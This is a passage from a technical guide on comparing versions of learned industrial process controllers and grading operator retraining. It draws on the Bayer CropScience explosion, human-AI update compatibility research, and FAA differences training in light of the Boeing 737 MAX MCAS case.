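OSHA also cited Bayer for training failures. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the agency cited 15 violations in February 2009. *Bayer CropScience, LP*, a republished set of OSHA enforcement data, now lists 13 violations and $143,000 in penalties. The citations include violations of the requirements for initial training, refresher training, and, under paragraph (l)(5), updating operating procedures after a change.

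Bayer also agreed to a $5.6 million settlement with the federal government in 2015. According to EPA's *Bayer CropScience to Enhance Safeguards at Chemical Facilities in Four States* (2015), the government's complaint alleged that employees were not fully trained to understand or operate the new control system. The settlement and citations show that regulators took the training failures seriously, but they add little to the Board's evidence about what caused the explosion.

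### What carries over to learned controllers

The managers' assumption about training is the easiest mistake to repeat. An operator who has used one version of a learned controller for three months may seem to need no briefing on the next because they already know the screens and switches, even though everything except the screens may have changed. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots moving to the 737 MAX, as discussed in the section on how much retraining an update needs.

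The board operator misread the rising temperature as a sign that the heater was working and the rising pressure as a sign that the vent was blocked. Both mistakes were reasonable for someone used to the old vessel. On the example column, an operator may expect the learned controller to add steam after a change in feed. If the temperature then rises, the operator may attribute the rise to the controller and miss another cause, such as a steam valve stuck open. A briefing should therefore cover both what the controller is likely to do and what the operator would see if something else caused the change.

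The forgotten bypass could happen in almost the same way with a learned controller. Engineers testing a new version might disable a hard limit or an interlock to see how the controller behaves without it, then forget to restore it. This would be a serious error on the example column, where the hard limits and the interlock protect against behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Someone who did not do the testing should check that each of them is active before the new version takes control.

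The equipment failures are less relevant to an ordinary retraining, which involves no new valves or piping. A retraining is also much easier to reverse. Bayer could not have put the Honeywell system back mid-startup, but the example column's operators can switch to the PID loops within moments, and its engineers can reload the previous version. Operators are therefore under less pressure to keep using a new system that is behaving oddly, provided they know they are allowed to switch it off.

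The most important difference is that Bayer's engineers could have described their change in full. They could have listed the new units, the screens, the solvent ratio and the state of each interlock, and operators could have learned that list before the restart. Even the software error that Bayer found afterwards was in logic that an engineer could read. During the upgrade, someone had changed the treater's temperature control without documenting it. As a result, the valves to the heater and the cooler both closed when the system switched from heating to cooling. The Board concluded that the error did not cause the explosion, because full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then.

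Engineers can give operators only a partial description of a learned controller. The accident is good evidence that withholding a simple, available description from operators is dangerous, but it provides no evidence about how well operators cope after careful training on an incomplete one.

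## Describing how the controller's behaviour has changed

The engineers on the example column cannot tell from the network's parameters how retraining changed the controller, so they compare the behaviour of the old and new versions on states recorded at the plant and in simulated upsets. The comparison should produce a few sentences that an operator can use and a list of the differences the engineers could not explain.

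### Replaying a month of plant data

The plant stores every sensor reading that the controller uses, minute by minute. Thirty days of these readings give 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 states. The engineers feed each state to the old version and to the new one, on a computer with no connection to the valves, and note the valve positions that each version requests. The difference for one state is the larger of the differences on the two valves:

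$$d=\max\bigl(|s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}|,\;|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|\bigr)$$

Here $s$ and $r$ are the requested positions of the steam and reflux valves, as percentages of their full range.

Engineers should first check that the old version's replayed requests match the ones it made when it was in control during those 30 days. If they don't, the stored data lack something the controller uses, possibly information from earlier readings. For example, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for industrial air compressors whose network carries information forward from earlier time steps. To replay a controller like that, engineers need the readings that led up to each state as well as the state itself.

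The engineers should also compare the two versions' outputs before the hard limits are applied. If the old version outputs 82% reflux and the new one outputs 95%, a limit of 80% puts the valve in the same place both times. The operator would see no change until someone raised the limit.

On the example column, the two versions differ by more than 5% of valve range in 864 of the 43,200 states, which is 2% of them, or a little over 14 hours in the month. The 5% threshold is a judgement about what matters to an operator. The engineers should set it before they see the results, because they could otherwise make an update look small by raising it. They should also count separate episodes. Neighbouring minutes resemble each other, so the 864 states might be about thirty half-hour episodes on different days, or they might all fall on one day.

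### Turning the differences into sentences

The engineers next sort the 864 states by operating condition, such as feed rate, column pressure or cooling water temperature. About 70% of them (605) occurred when the feed was above 90% of its design rate. In these states, the new version sets the reflux valve 5 to 12 percentage points further open than the old one did. An operator could use this guidance: "Above 90% feed, expect the reflux valve to sit 5 to 12 points further open than before. If it does this at lower feed, look for another cause."

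The sentence also needs checking in the other direction, by counting how often the versions differed while the feed was above 90%. If the feed was that high for 720 minutes of the month and the versions differed in 605 of them, or 84%, the sentence is a good guide. If the feed was that high for 6,000 minutes, the same 605 minutes would make the sentence right only about one time in ten, and operators would soon stop believing it.

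The engineers find no condition shared by the other 259 states, which add up to more than four hours. They have to report these states as unexplained rather than discard them as noise. This includes any that coincide with a faulty transmitter, because the controller will have to operate with faulty transmitters again.

When sorting by eye fails, software can search for the conditions in which a controller's behaviour has changed. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*. They compared a self-driving system with a version retrained on newly collected data, much like the column's quarterly update, and searched a driving simulator for scenes in which the two behaved differently. In one scene, the original stopped for a pedestrian in the rain, while the retrained version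 kept its speed and passed close by. They then fitted many small decision trees to the differences, turned the branches into IF-rules, and kept the rules that helped most in predicting the size of a difference.

This produced about 29 rules per run, with two conditions each on average. One rule, in plain words, was that the retrained version did worse when the car was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. Four industry experts rated ten rules each. They called the rules easy or very easy to understand in 31 of 40 ratings, and considerably or very useful for choosing what to test in 30 of 40. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether the experts could predict the car's next move after reading the rules, which is closer to what a board operator has to do.

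The rules also covered every difference that the search had found, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because with up to 30 rules, some rule will apply to almost any case. A plant could clear its list of 259 unexplained states just by adding rules. A simple safeguard is to find the rules on the first 20 days of data and test them on the last ten. A rule that fails this test does not count as an explanation, and its states go back on the unexplained list.

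### What one-step replay misses

Replay takes each recorded state as given, but the old version helped to produce those states. Bloor and colleagues write the probability of a path $\tau$ through the plant's states as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p_0(x_0)\prod_{t}\pi_t(u_t\mid x_t)\;p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ is the control move, $\pi$ is the controller's policy, and the last factor is how the plant responds. The policy appears at every step, so changing it changes which states the plant visits. Replay uses the new policy for one step and then returns the plant to the old path.

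Small differences between versions can build up over time. Suppose the new version holds the steam valve 2 percentage points lower than the old one in every recorded state. The replay flags nothing because the difference is always below the 5% threshold. But with less steam, a little more of the light hydrocarbon stays in the liquid at the bottom of the column. If this excess grows by 0.1 percentage points a minute and the controller doesn't correct it, it will reach 6 percentage points after an hour.

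The replay cannot show how the new version would respond if light hydrocarbon accumulated in the column, because the old version never let that happen during the month the data cover. The new version might add steam gently, or it might open the steam valve wide, boil off the accumulated hydrocarbon all at once and push up the pressure.

Replay can also make a change look larger than it is. If the new version makes the same move one minute earlier, the replay shows a large difference for that minute, although the column ends up in nearly the same state.

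To see how the versions behave over time, the engineers start a simulator from a recorded state, let each version control the simulated column for two hours with the same feed and disturbances, and compare the peak pressure and product composition. They should do this from the 864 states where the versions differed. They should also use a random sample of the states where the versions seemed to agree, because slow drift starts there.

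### Simulated upsets

The plant may not lose cooling water during a month of ordinary running, so the engineers have to simulate that loss, along with feed surges, falling steam pressure, stuck valves and failed transmitters. They test both versions of the controller on the same upset from the same starting state. They note which valve each version moves first, how long it takes, how high the pressure goes, and whether the interlock has to act.

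The right response to an upset is often unclear, so a difference between versions does not show which one is worse. Yousefizadeh and colleagues dealt with this by specifying how behaviour should change when conditions change. For example, their car should slow down if a pedestrian appears, whatever its speed was before. A comparable relation for the column might be that losing more cooling water should never make the controller add steam. If the old version satisfies this relation and the new one breaks it, the update has made the controller worse in that respect, even if nobody knows the ideal valve position.

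The engineers should run any surprising case more than once. When Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated their simulations, 53 of 412 apparent differences, or 13%, fell below the threshold or proved invalid.

They also found that the choice of scenarios strongly affects the results. When they started the search from scenes recorded in earlier runs and penalised departures from them, it found about a third fewer distinct differences, and the average severity fell from 1.41 to 0.91 on their scale. A plant that simulates only upsets from its own history should therefore expect to find fewer and milder differences than a wider search would.

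Searching for failures matters most when they are rare. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for simulated encounters in which a new aircraft collision-avoidance system let two aircraft come dangerously close and the existing system did not. Both systems are very safe, so random simulation would hardly ever produce such an encounter. The researchers used a learning algorithm to steer the disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, towards encounters that were likely to occur and in which only the new system did badly. From 2,700 starting situations they kept 27,000 paths, 28 of which contained such a failure.

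The new system was safer overall: searches found 28 cases in which only the new system failed and 39 in which only the old one did. In some of the 28, the new system warned the pilots later than the old one. It was designed to warn later because this reduces unnecessary alerts. On the column, operators most need to hear about upsets that the old version managed and the new one mishandles.

### The rule of three

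Engineers often want a number for how safe the new version is during upsets. If it did not fail in any of $n$ simulated upsets, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate.

Suppose the new version fails with an unknown probability $p$ in each upset, where failing means that the pressure reaches the interlock's limit. If the upsets are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

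$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 upsets, the bound is about 1% per upset. If the column has five real upsets a year, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every 20 years on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a failure.

The bound applies to the whole mix of upsets. If 280 of the 300 were feed surges and 20 were losses of cooling water, the bound for cooling-water losses alone is about 14%. The engineers should report the count for each kind of upset, because the overall figure doesn't show whether the most dangerous kind was tested only a few times.

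The calculation also assumes that the engineers drew the upsets at random from something like the range the real column will meet, so it does not apply to a directed search. The 28 failures in 27,000 paths are not a failure rate, because the search was steering towards failures. A plant needs a searched set of upsets to find differences and a separate random set to calculate the bound. If engineers retrain the controller after a failure, they need fresh upsets for the next test, because they may only have taught it to pass the old ones.

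The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that simulated upsets resemble real ones. Engineers can vary the simulator's parameters, such as how quickly the cooling water fails, but Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the model's structure. If the simulator leaves out how vapour behaves when the condenser floods, varying its parameters will not add it. Testing the controller in the simulator that trained it is especially weak, because the controller and the simulator share the same errors.

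*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes a learned controller tested on a factory heating network at a research site. The engineers had calibrated their simulator against the real system, and its energy totals were within about 6% of measurements over two days. In simulation, the learned controller beat the conventional one on both operating cost and temperature. On the real network it cost slightly more to run, and its deviation from the temperature target was 3.5 °C, against 1.1 °C for the conventional controller. The paper notes that the real runs started from different conditions, and they lasted only three days, so the comparison is rough. But the learned controller had done better on temperature over 90 simulated days, and good results on simulated upsets could mislead a plant in the same way.

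### Showing people where two versions disagree

The engineers may end up with hundreds of differences, and nobody can study them all. Research on comparing policies suggests which ones to show.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a method that runs one policy in a simulation and checks at every step what a second policy would have done. Where the two choose different actions, the method runs the second policy for a few steps, then returns to that point and continues with the first. It ranks these disagreements by the difference in value between the two resulting situations. This filters out cases such as two cars overtaking on different sides and ending up in the same place. The method also captures some of the cumulative effect that one-step replay misses, but only over five or ten steps.

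In a test of the method, 74 people recruited online watched short video clips of agents playing the arcade game Frogger and picked the better player. One group saw clips of the two agents disagreeing. The other saw the most important moments for each agent, chosen separately. The disagreement group did better on all three pairs of agents. Both groups were about equally confident, so people who saw the less useful clips apparently did not realise that the clips were less useful.

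In a further test, 45 people watched summaries of agents driving on a simulated motorway and judged which traits each agent showed. The results were mixed. Each summary had only five clips, and some of them misled viewers. In one, an agent trained to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was. Five example upsets on the column could mislead operators in the same way if they all began at low feed. The method also ranks disagreements by the agents' estimates of how good a situation is, and those estimates can be wrong. A plant would do better to rank disagreements by peak pressure or another physical measure.

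In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct an agent that moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the software proposed a different policy as the update. One group then saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had just corrected the agent. A second group saw them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most, and a third saw them on a random board. The fourth group saw only a notice that the agent had changed.

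When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, people who saw the board with the greatest difference judged correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board judged correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Everyone who saw a comparison knew beforehand that updates could do harm. People were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, so operators' approval would be a poor way to test the examples in a briefing.

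Replaying last month's normal operation of the column is equivalent to showing the familiar board. An operator who watches the two versions agree for hours may reasonably conclude that little has changed. The operator is likely to learn more from the simulated loss of cooling water, where the versions act differently. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants were members of the public judging whether a simple agent had improved, whereas board operators are experts who have to anticipate a controller's moves and recognise when something else is wrong. Showing only the largest differences can also hide how common they are, so each example should come with its frequency.

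### Explaining the controller or making it simpler

Comparing two versions of the controller shows where they differ but not why. Engineers can apply several methods intended to explain what a controller responds to, first to the old version and then to the new one.

Bezold and colleagues used three methods on their compressor controller. They fed it hand-made states, such as low pressure with rising demand, to see whether its response made physical sense. They measured how much its output changed when each input changed slightly. They also used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Pressure and the demand forecast mattered most. On the example column, the same analysis might show that the new version relies on a temperature transmitter that the old one ignored.

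Averages over many states can hide the rare state in which a normally minor input dominates. Tests with hand-made states cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. Bezold and colleagues call for more work on rare situations before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical use.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to tools like these. An engineer can ask in plain English why a controller made a move, or what would have happened under a more cautious one, and the system picks a method, runs it and describes the result. The paper tests the system on a simulated process of four connected water tanks. It matched questions to the right method 96.7% of the time, but that figure does not measure whether its explanations were true. The system explains individual decisions, and the paper leaves explaining the policy as a whole to future work.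 It could help an engineer investigate some of the 259 unexplained states one at a time, as long as the engineer checks its text against the underlying numbers.

Another approach is to train a decision tree to copy the network. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the feed is above 90%, that ends in an action. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports trees with 3 to 31 questions, copied from a learned heat-pump controller using two months of data and tested on 14 further days. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts back a large tree in stages. Both papers treat smaller trees as more readable. That is plausible, but measuring a tree's size doesn't replace asking operators to predict the controller's moves from it.

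A tree can also behave differently from the controller it copies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree copied from a network that balances a pole. The network adjusts its push smoothly and holds the pole upright. The tree can only choose among fixed pushes, so it keeps switching direction and the pole swings within a small range. An operator who learned the column's behaviour from such a tree might expect the steam valve to jump between positions and mistake smooth movement for a fault.

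A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that a simplified copy behaves like the original policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a copy of a game-playing policy that chose the same action 82.9% of the time but played badly. Another copy, of a different policy in a different game, agreed only 54.7% of the time but played very well. Agreement is even less informative for describing an update. A tree that perfectly described the old version of the column's controller would agree with the new version, to within 5% of valve range, in 98% of the month's states, yet show nothing about what had changed. Engineers should instead fit the tree to the difference between the two versions.

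The most thorough solution is to build a controller that is easier to describe. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, did this for a simulated batch polymerisation reactor. Their neural network sets 14 numbers in a recipe of the kind operators already use, such as the reactor's target temperature, the slope of the feed ramp and the constants of a conventional temperature loop. Conventional control then carries out the recipe, so the network does not move the valves directly.

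The resulting controller violated no process limits in 50 test batches with new starting conditions. The best controller trained to act on the process directly broke a limit in 1.54% of states. By the rule of three, 50 batches without a violation put the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation at about 6% per batch, so this test is encouraging but far from proof of safety.

With a recipe, engineers can describe an update as a change in 14 named quantities, and an operator can read the chosen values on a screen. In Brandner and Lucia's design, the network still picks these values and can pick different ones for each batch, and the recipe doesn't show why it chose them. A continuous process like the example column has no batch phases, but a similar design could let the network choose setpoints and tuning constants for the two PID loops within approved ranges.

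### The three-part record

The engineers write up the comparison in a record with three parts. The record for the example column might look like this:

| Part | Entry for this update |
|---|---|
| What changed | Above 90% feed, the controller asks for 5 to 12 points more reflux (605 of the 864 states that differ). In simulated losses of cooling water it raises reflux first and cuts steam later. The old version cut steam at once. |
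| What the hard limits fix | The reflux valve cannot open beyond 80%, whatever the controller requests. The steam valve has its own limit. The update changed neither. The limits do not control how fast the valves move within their ranges, or in what order. |
| What the engineers did not test or explain | 259 states with differences above 5% and no known common condition. Upsets with two faults at once. Whether the simulator matches a real loss of cooling water. |

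The hard limits should have their own part because they are the only statements about the controller's output that do not depend on data or simulation. They hold even if everything in the first part is wrong, provided that the separate logic works. Engineers should still avoid claiming too much for them, because a valve can stay within its limits and be in the wrong position for the conditions.

The record should state specifically what the engineers did not test or explain. An entry such as "Some behaviour remains uncertain" is true of every learned controller and gives readers nothing to act on. For the 259 states, the record should give the dates, the largest difference, the range of conditions, and what the engineers tried. The trainers need these details to prepare a briefing, and the managers need them to judge whether what remains unknown is acceptable.

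The engineers should also keep each released version so that they can compare versions more than one update apart. Four updates in a year could each move a valve by just under 5% in the same direction. None would cross the threshold, but together they would move it by almost 20%. An operator returning from six months' leave needs a comparison with the version they last used, which the two latest records do not provide.

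## Deciding how much retraining an update needs

The engineers' record lists how the column's controller has changed and what nobody could explain. The plant then has to decide whether operators can read about the change at the start of a shift or need two hours in a simulator. The size of the controller's improvement is a poor guide to this decision, because a better controller can make the operator and controller perform worse together.

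### Why a better controller can make the team worse

Operators cannot watch everything closely, so they learn where a controller needs watching. After a few months with one version, an operator on the example column may know that it handles feed surges well but reacts slowly when steam pressure falls. The operator therefore leaves it alone during feed surges and prepares to take over when steam pressure drops. If the next version handles falling steam pressure well but mishandles some feed surges, the operator will still be watching for drops in steam pressure instead of feed surges.

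Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives a medical example. A doctor uses a diagnostic model that is 95% accurate and finds it most helpful with older patients. An update raises its overall accuracy to 98% but adds errors for older patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model for those patients.

The experimental finding comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They built an assembly-line game designed for people recruited through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Over many rounds, each participant had to learn when to accept an AI system's answer and when to override it. The game needed no specialist knowledge, so the main thing to learn was where the system made mistakes.

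The researchers updated the system to a more accurate version at round 75. The team did worse after the update if the new version made errors where participants had learned to trust the old one, but benefited if it avoided such errors.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that team performance returns to its earlier level after the drop as people learn how the new version behaves, but warns that the period before it recovers could be dangerous. Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. The paper is philosophical and takes its evidence on team performance from Bansal and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

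### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the engineers run both versions of the column's controller through 100 simulated situations and count a situation as handled if the pressure stays below the interlock's limit. The old version handles 90 situations, and the new one handles 92, including 83 of the 90 that the old version handled. The compatibility score is 83/90, or about 0.92.

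The new version fixes nine of the old version's ten failures but introduces seven new ones, all in situations where operators had learned not to check the controller.

HSE's working assumption that an operator fails to act about one time in ten gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose operators watch only the ten situations that the old version could not handle, and rescue nine out of ten of the failures they are watching for. The number of situations that end well is then:

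$$\begin{aligned}\text{old version:}\quad & 90+0.9\times 10=99\\ \text{new version, old habits:}\quad & 92+0.9\times 1=92.9\\ \text{new version, after retraining:}\quad & 92+0.9\times 8=99.2\end{aligned}$$

The updated controller handles two more situations in 100 correctly than the old version, but the team handles about six fewer until the operators learn the new pattern. After that, the team does very slightly better than before. The middle figure is pessimistic because it assumes operators catch none of the seven new failures. If alarms drew their attention to half of them, the total would be about 96, still lower than with the old version.

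The score treats every situation as equally important, which could mislead plant staff. An update could score 0.99 even if the one situation it breaks is the loss of cooling water. The engineers should therefore report the score together with the situations behind it.

The score also misses changes that operators would notice but that cause no failure. If the new version responds to a loss of cooling water by adjusting reflux first and this keeps the pressure below the limit, the score counts the response as compatible, although an operator who expects a steam cut may switch the controller off halfway through. The behaviour comparison catches such changes, so the engineers need both measures.

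### Retraining that penalises new errors

Engineers can make an update more compatible when they train it. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

$$\text{total loss}=L(h_2)+\lambda\,D(h_1,h_2)$$

Here $h_1$ is the old model, $h_2$ is the new one, and $L$ is the ordinary loss. $D$, which Microsoft calls the dissonance, counts only the new model's errors on cases that the old model got right. The weight $\lambda$ sets the extra penalty for those errors. With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary retraining. As $\lambda$ grows, training puts more emphasis on preserving the old model's correct answers, but the new model gains less accuracy overall.

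The researchers tried the method on three classification tasks from high-stakes fields. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on any of them. Adding the penalty usually improved compatibility a fair amount before accuracy fell much, although full compatibility reduced accuracy more. Where that loss is too great, according to Microsoft's account, users need a good explanation of how the model has changed. A plant can therefore accept somewhat worse controller performance to reduce the retraining an update needs, and train operators on the changes that remain.

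For the example column, the engineers could penalize the new version in simulated training whenever it fails in an upset that the old one managed. The new version would still be free to change its response wherever the old one failed, which it would not be if it were trained to copy the old one's outputs. But the penalty applies only to upsets in the training set, as the simulator represents them.

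### How far the finding applies to a control room

Participants in the game judged one piece of advice at a time, whereas board operators supervise a controller that keeps moving the valves and do not accept or reject each move. By the time they suspect a problem, the controller may have been making bad moves for several minutes. But they are also trained professionals with alarms, procedures and colleagues, so they may catch failures that an online participant would miss. Engineers therefore cannot use the size of the drop in the game to predict the size of any drop on a column.

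Relearning is probably much slower in a control room. Participants had 75 rounds to learn the first version. If the column has five upsets a year and the engineers update the controller quarterly, each version will be in service for about 1.25 upsets, shared among five crews. If upsets occur at random, nearly four in five crews will never see a given version in an upset. Operators can learn on shift how a version behaves in normal operation, but the plant has to teach them how it behaves in upsets some other way.

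These numbers also weaken the case for a large drop, since a crew that rarely saw the old version in an upset has few habits to unlearn. Its expectations will come from earlier briefings, other crews' stories, or the PID loops. Those expectations may still be wrong for the new version, but operators may hold them less firmly.

More recent research supports parts of the argument. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied people who had to request a new machine translation only when they judged the current one bad enough to make a question-answering system fail. On average, their choices got slightly better with each question. This fits the idea that people learn a system's errors gradually, case by case, but the participants were learning a system, not relearning one after an update. An update changes a system's pattern of errors, and *Navigating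 AI Errors* (2026) points out that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

Solomon and colleagues cite earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that merely telling users a model has been updated can help repair their trust after a failure. A short notice that reads only "controller updated" could therefore make operators more willing to rely on the new version without helping them judge when they should.

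### How aviation matches training to a change

Airlines have a similar problem when pilots move to a new variant of an aircraft they already fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long graded the training for such moves. Under its current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), a board compares the new aircraft with the one pilots know and assigns each difference a level from A to E.

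| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor or obvious | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time |
| B | A system or procedure that needs explaining | Lecture, video or computer course | Questions or a task on that system |
| C | Affects skill in part of a task | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Demonstration on such a device |
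| D | Affects whole tasks | Simulated flying in real time | Real-time scenarios covering the differences |
| E | Affects whole tasks so much that only high fidelity will do | Full flight simulator, or the aircraft itself | Normally a full proficiency check |

The board lists each difference in a table, with columns for whether it changes how the aircraft flies and whether it changes a procedure. In the FAA's sample tables, guidance bars that start at 12° instead of 8° need only level A. A new speedbrake with variable positions changes both the flying and the procedure, and needs level D. The levels for training and checking can differ, so pilots might practise on a device and then answer questions as the check.

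For level A, the FAA asks whether safety would suffer if a pilot never read the information or forgot it. This test is stricter than asking whether the change is small, because even a one-line change to a control rule can fail it.

The FAA also tries out the manufacturer's proposed course on selected pilots, then tests them to see whether it worked. According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, since the 737 MAX accidents the boards that evaluate transport aircraft must include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers.

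### The 737 MAX: a low grade for a change that pilots did not know about

Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. Its larger engines changed the aerodynamics, and in one extreme test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the nose tended to pitch up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

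The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) includes a statement of facts that Boeing accepts as true. In June 2015, Boeing told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally include. Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could act from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, which covered nearly all of the aircraft's speeds, including those around takeoff and landing.

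Boeing told the FAA staff who certified the aircraft's airworthiness about this change, but did not tell the group that set the training. In August 2016 that group provisionally chose level B. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing accepts that the two men then concealed the change and that the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report. The final report, published in July 2017, required level B and did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials that airlines gave their pilots.

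Boeing had strong financial reasons to want level B. A pilot could complete it on a tablet, whereas level D meant travelling to a full flight simulator. The FAA estimated that the approved computer course took about two hours. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that avoiding simulator training was a design objective of the programme. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably.

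Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough. It assumed that a pilot could respond to an MCAS problem in about four seconds, KTVQ reported in September 2020. But the House Committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software, killing all 189 people on board. According to Fortune (2024), the pilots did not know that the software existed. The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew regained control after an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser motor. Their captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had needed to do this.

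In November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that false sensor readings could make the aircraft pitch down, and the FAA issued a similar emergency directive. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing all 157 people on board. Fortune reports that the pilots knew about the software but could not control the aircraft. The written warnings were roughly what level A provides, and the failure left the crew only minutes to act.

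Better training might not have saved either flight, because the design was unsafe. MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. PBS reported that Boeing made the software less powerful and had it use two sensors before the aircraft flew again. The training also changed. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and that September a panel of 737 pilots met near London to evaluate proposed new training requirements. Regulators let the aircraft fly again after grounding it for 20 months.

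A plant could easily make the same mistakes with a controller update. Managers might promise before the behaviour comparison that operators will need only a notice, because simulator time is expensive. Engineers might change the controller after the trainers have chosen the training, as Boeing did with MCAS. The simplest protection is to treat the grade as void after any later change to the controller, until somebody has compared the final version with the one operators know. The trainers should also get the comparison record directly from the engineers who wrote it, and the manager who pays for training should not choose its level alone.

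The training target also affected the MAX's design. According to the House Committee, Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. A plant that treats training only as a cost might similarly reject a new operator screen that would make the controller easier to supervise.

MCAS and Bayer's new control system were both conventional software that engineers could have described in full. For a learned controller, the grade must also account for what the engineers could not explain.

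### Grades for controller updates

The table below adapts the five levels to the example column. The times are based on judgement, and a plant should adjust them after seeing how operators perform.

| Grade | When to use it | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: notice | The difference is small or obvious, and forgetting it would do no harm | Half a page, read at the start of a shift | One question |
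| B: briefing | The controller behaves differently in normal operation, but operators do the same things as before | 30-minute talk with plots of real examples | A few questions |
| C: task practice | Operators must do one task differently, such as using a new screen or switch | Exercise on a copy of the console | Do the task once without help |
| D: simulator session | The controller acts differently in an upset, or fails where the old version coped | Two hours of simulated upsets | Handle one upset without help |
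| E: requalification | The operator's whole job changes, for instance when the controller moves from advisory mode to closed loop | A course like a new operator's | Full assessment before running the console alone |

The FAA requires no check for level A at the time of training. The table adds one question so that the plant can show that operators understood every update.

Each difference gets its own grade. The latest version holds the reflux valve 5 to 12 points further open when the feed is above 90%. Operators need to know that this is normal, but they don't have to do anything, so it is grade B. The new response to a loss of cooling water is grade D, because the controller now cuts steam later and operators have to judge in real time whether the response is working. One two-hour session can cover both differences.

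The 259 unexplained states cannot be grade A, because nobody understands them well enough to be confident that forgetting about them is harmless. No session can teach operators what the controller will do in those states, but operators can practise recognising unexpected behaviour and switching to the PID loops. Grade D is therefore the sensible choice unless the engineers can show that none of the differences matters.

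Other updates would get different grades. If the only change is that the reflux valve may open to 90% instead of 80%, a briefing is probably enough, provided simulated upsets turn out the same. If the controller also takes over the condenser's cooling-water valve, operators need at least grade D, because they used to move that valve themselves. A software patch with no differences in replay, simulated upsets or screens needs no grade. The FAA likewise assigns no level when a difference affects neither safety nor what a pilot needs to know or do.

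Operators' past skill with the screens should not lower an update's retraining grade. Bayer's managers made this mistake when they assumed that operators' experience on one unit would carry over to another.

A plant can copy the FAA's practice of testing the training before relying on it. It could give the proposed session to two board operators, one new and one experienced, and then have each handle a simulated loss of cooling water. If either one misreads the controller, the plant should improve the session or raise the grade before training the other 18. A trial this small takes little effort and can reveal an obvious problem, but it can't prove that the session works.

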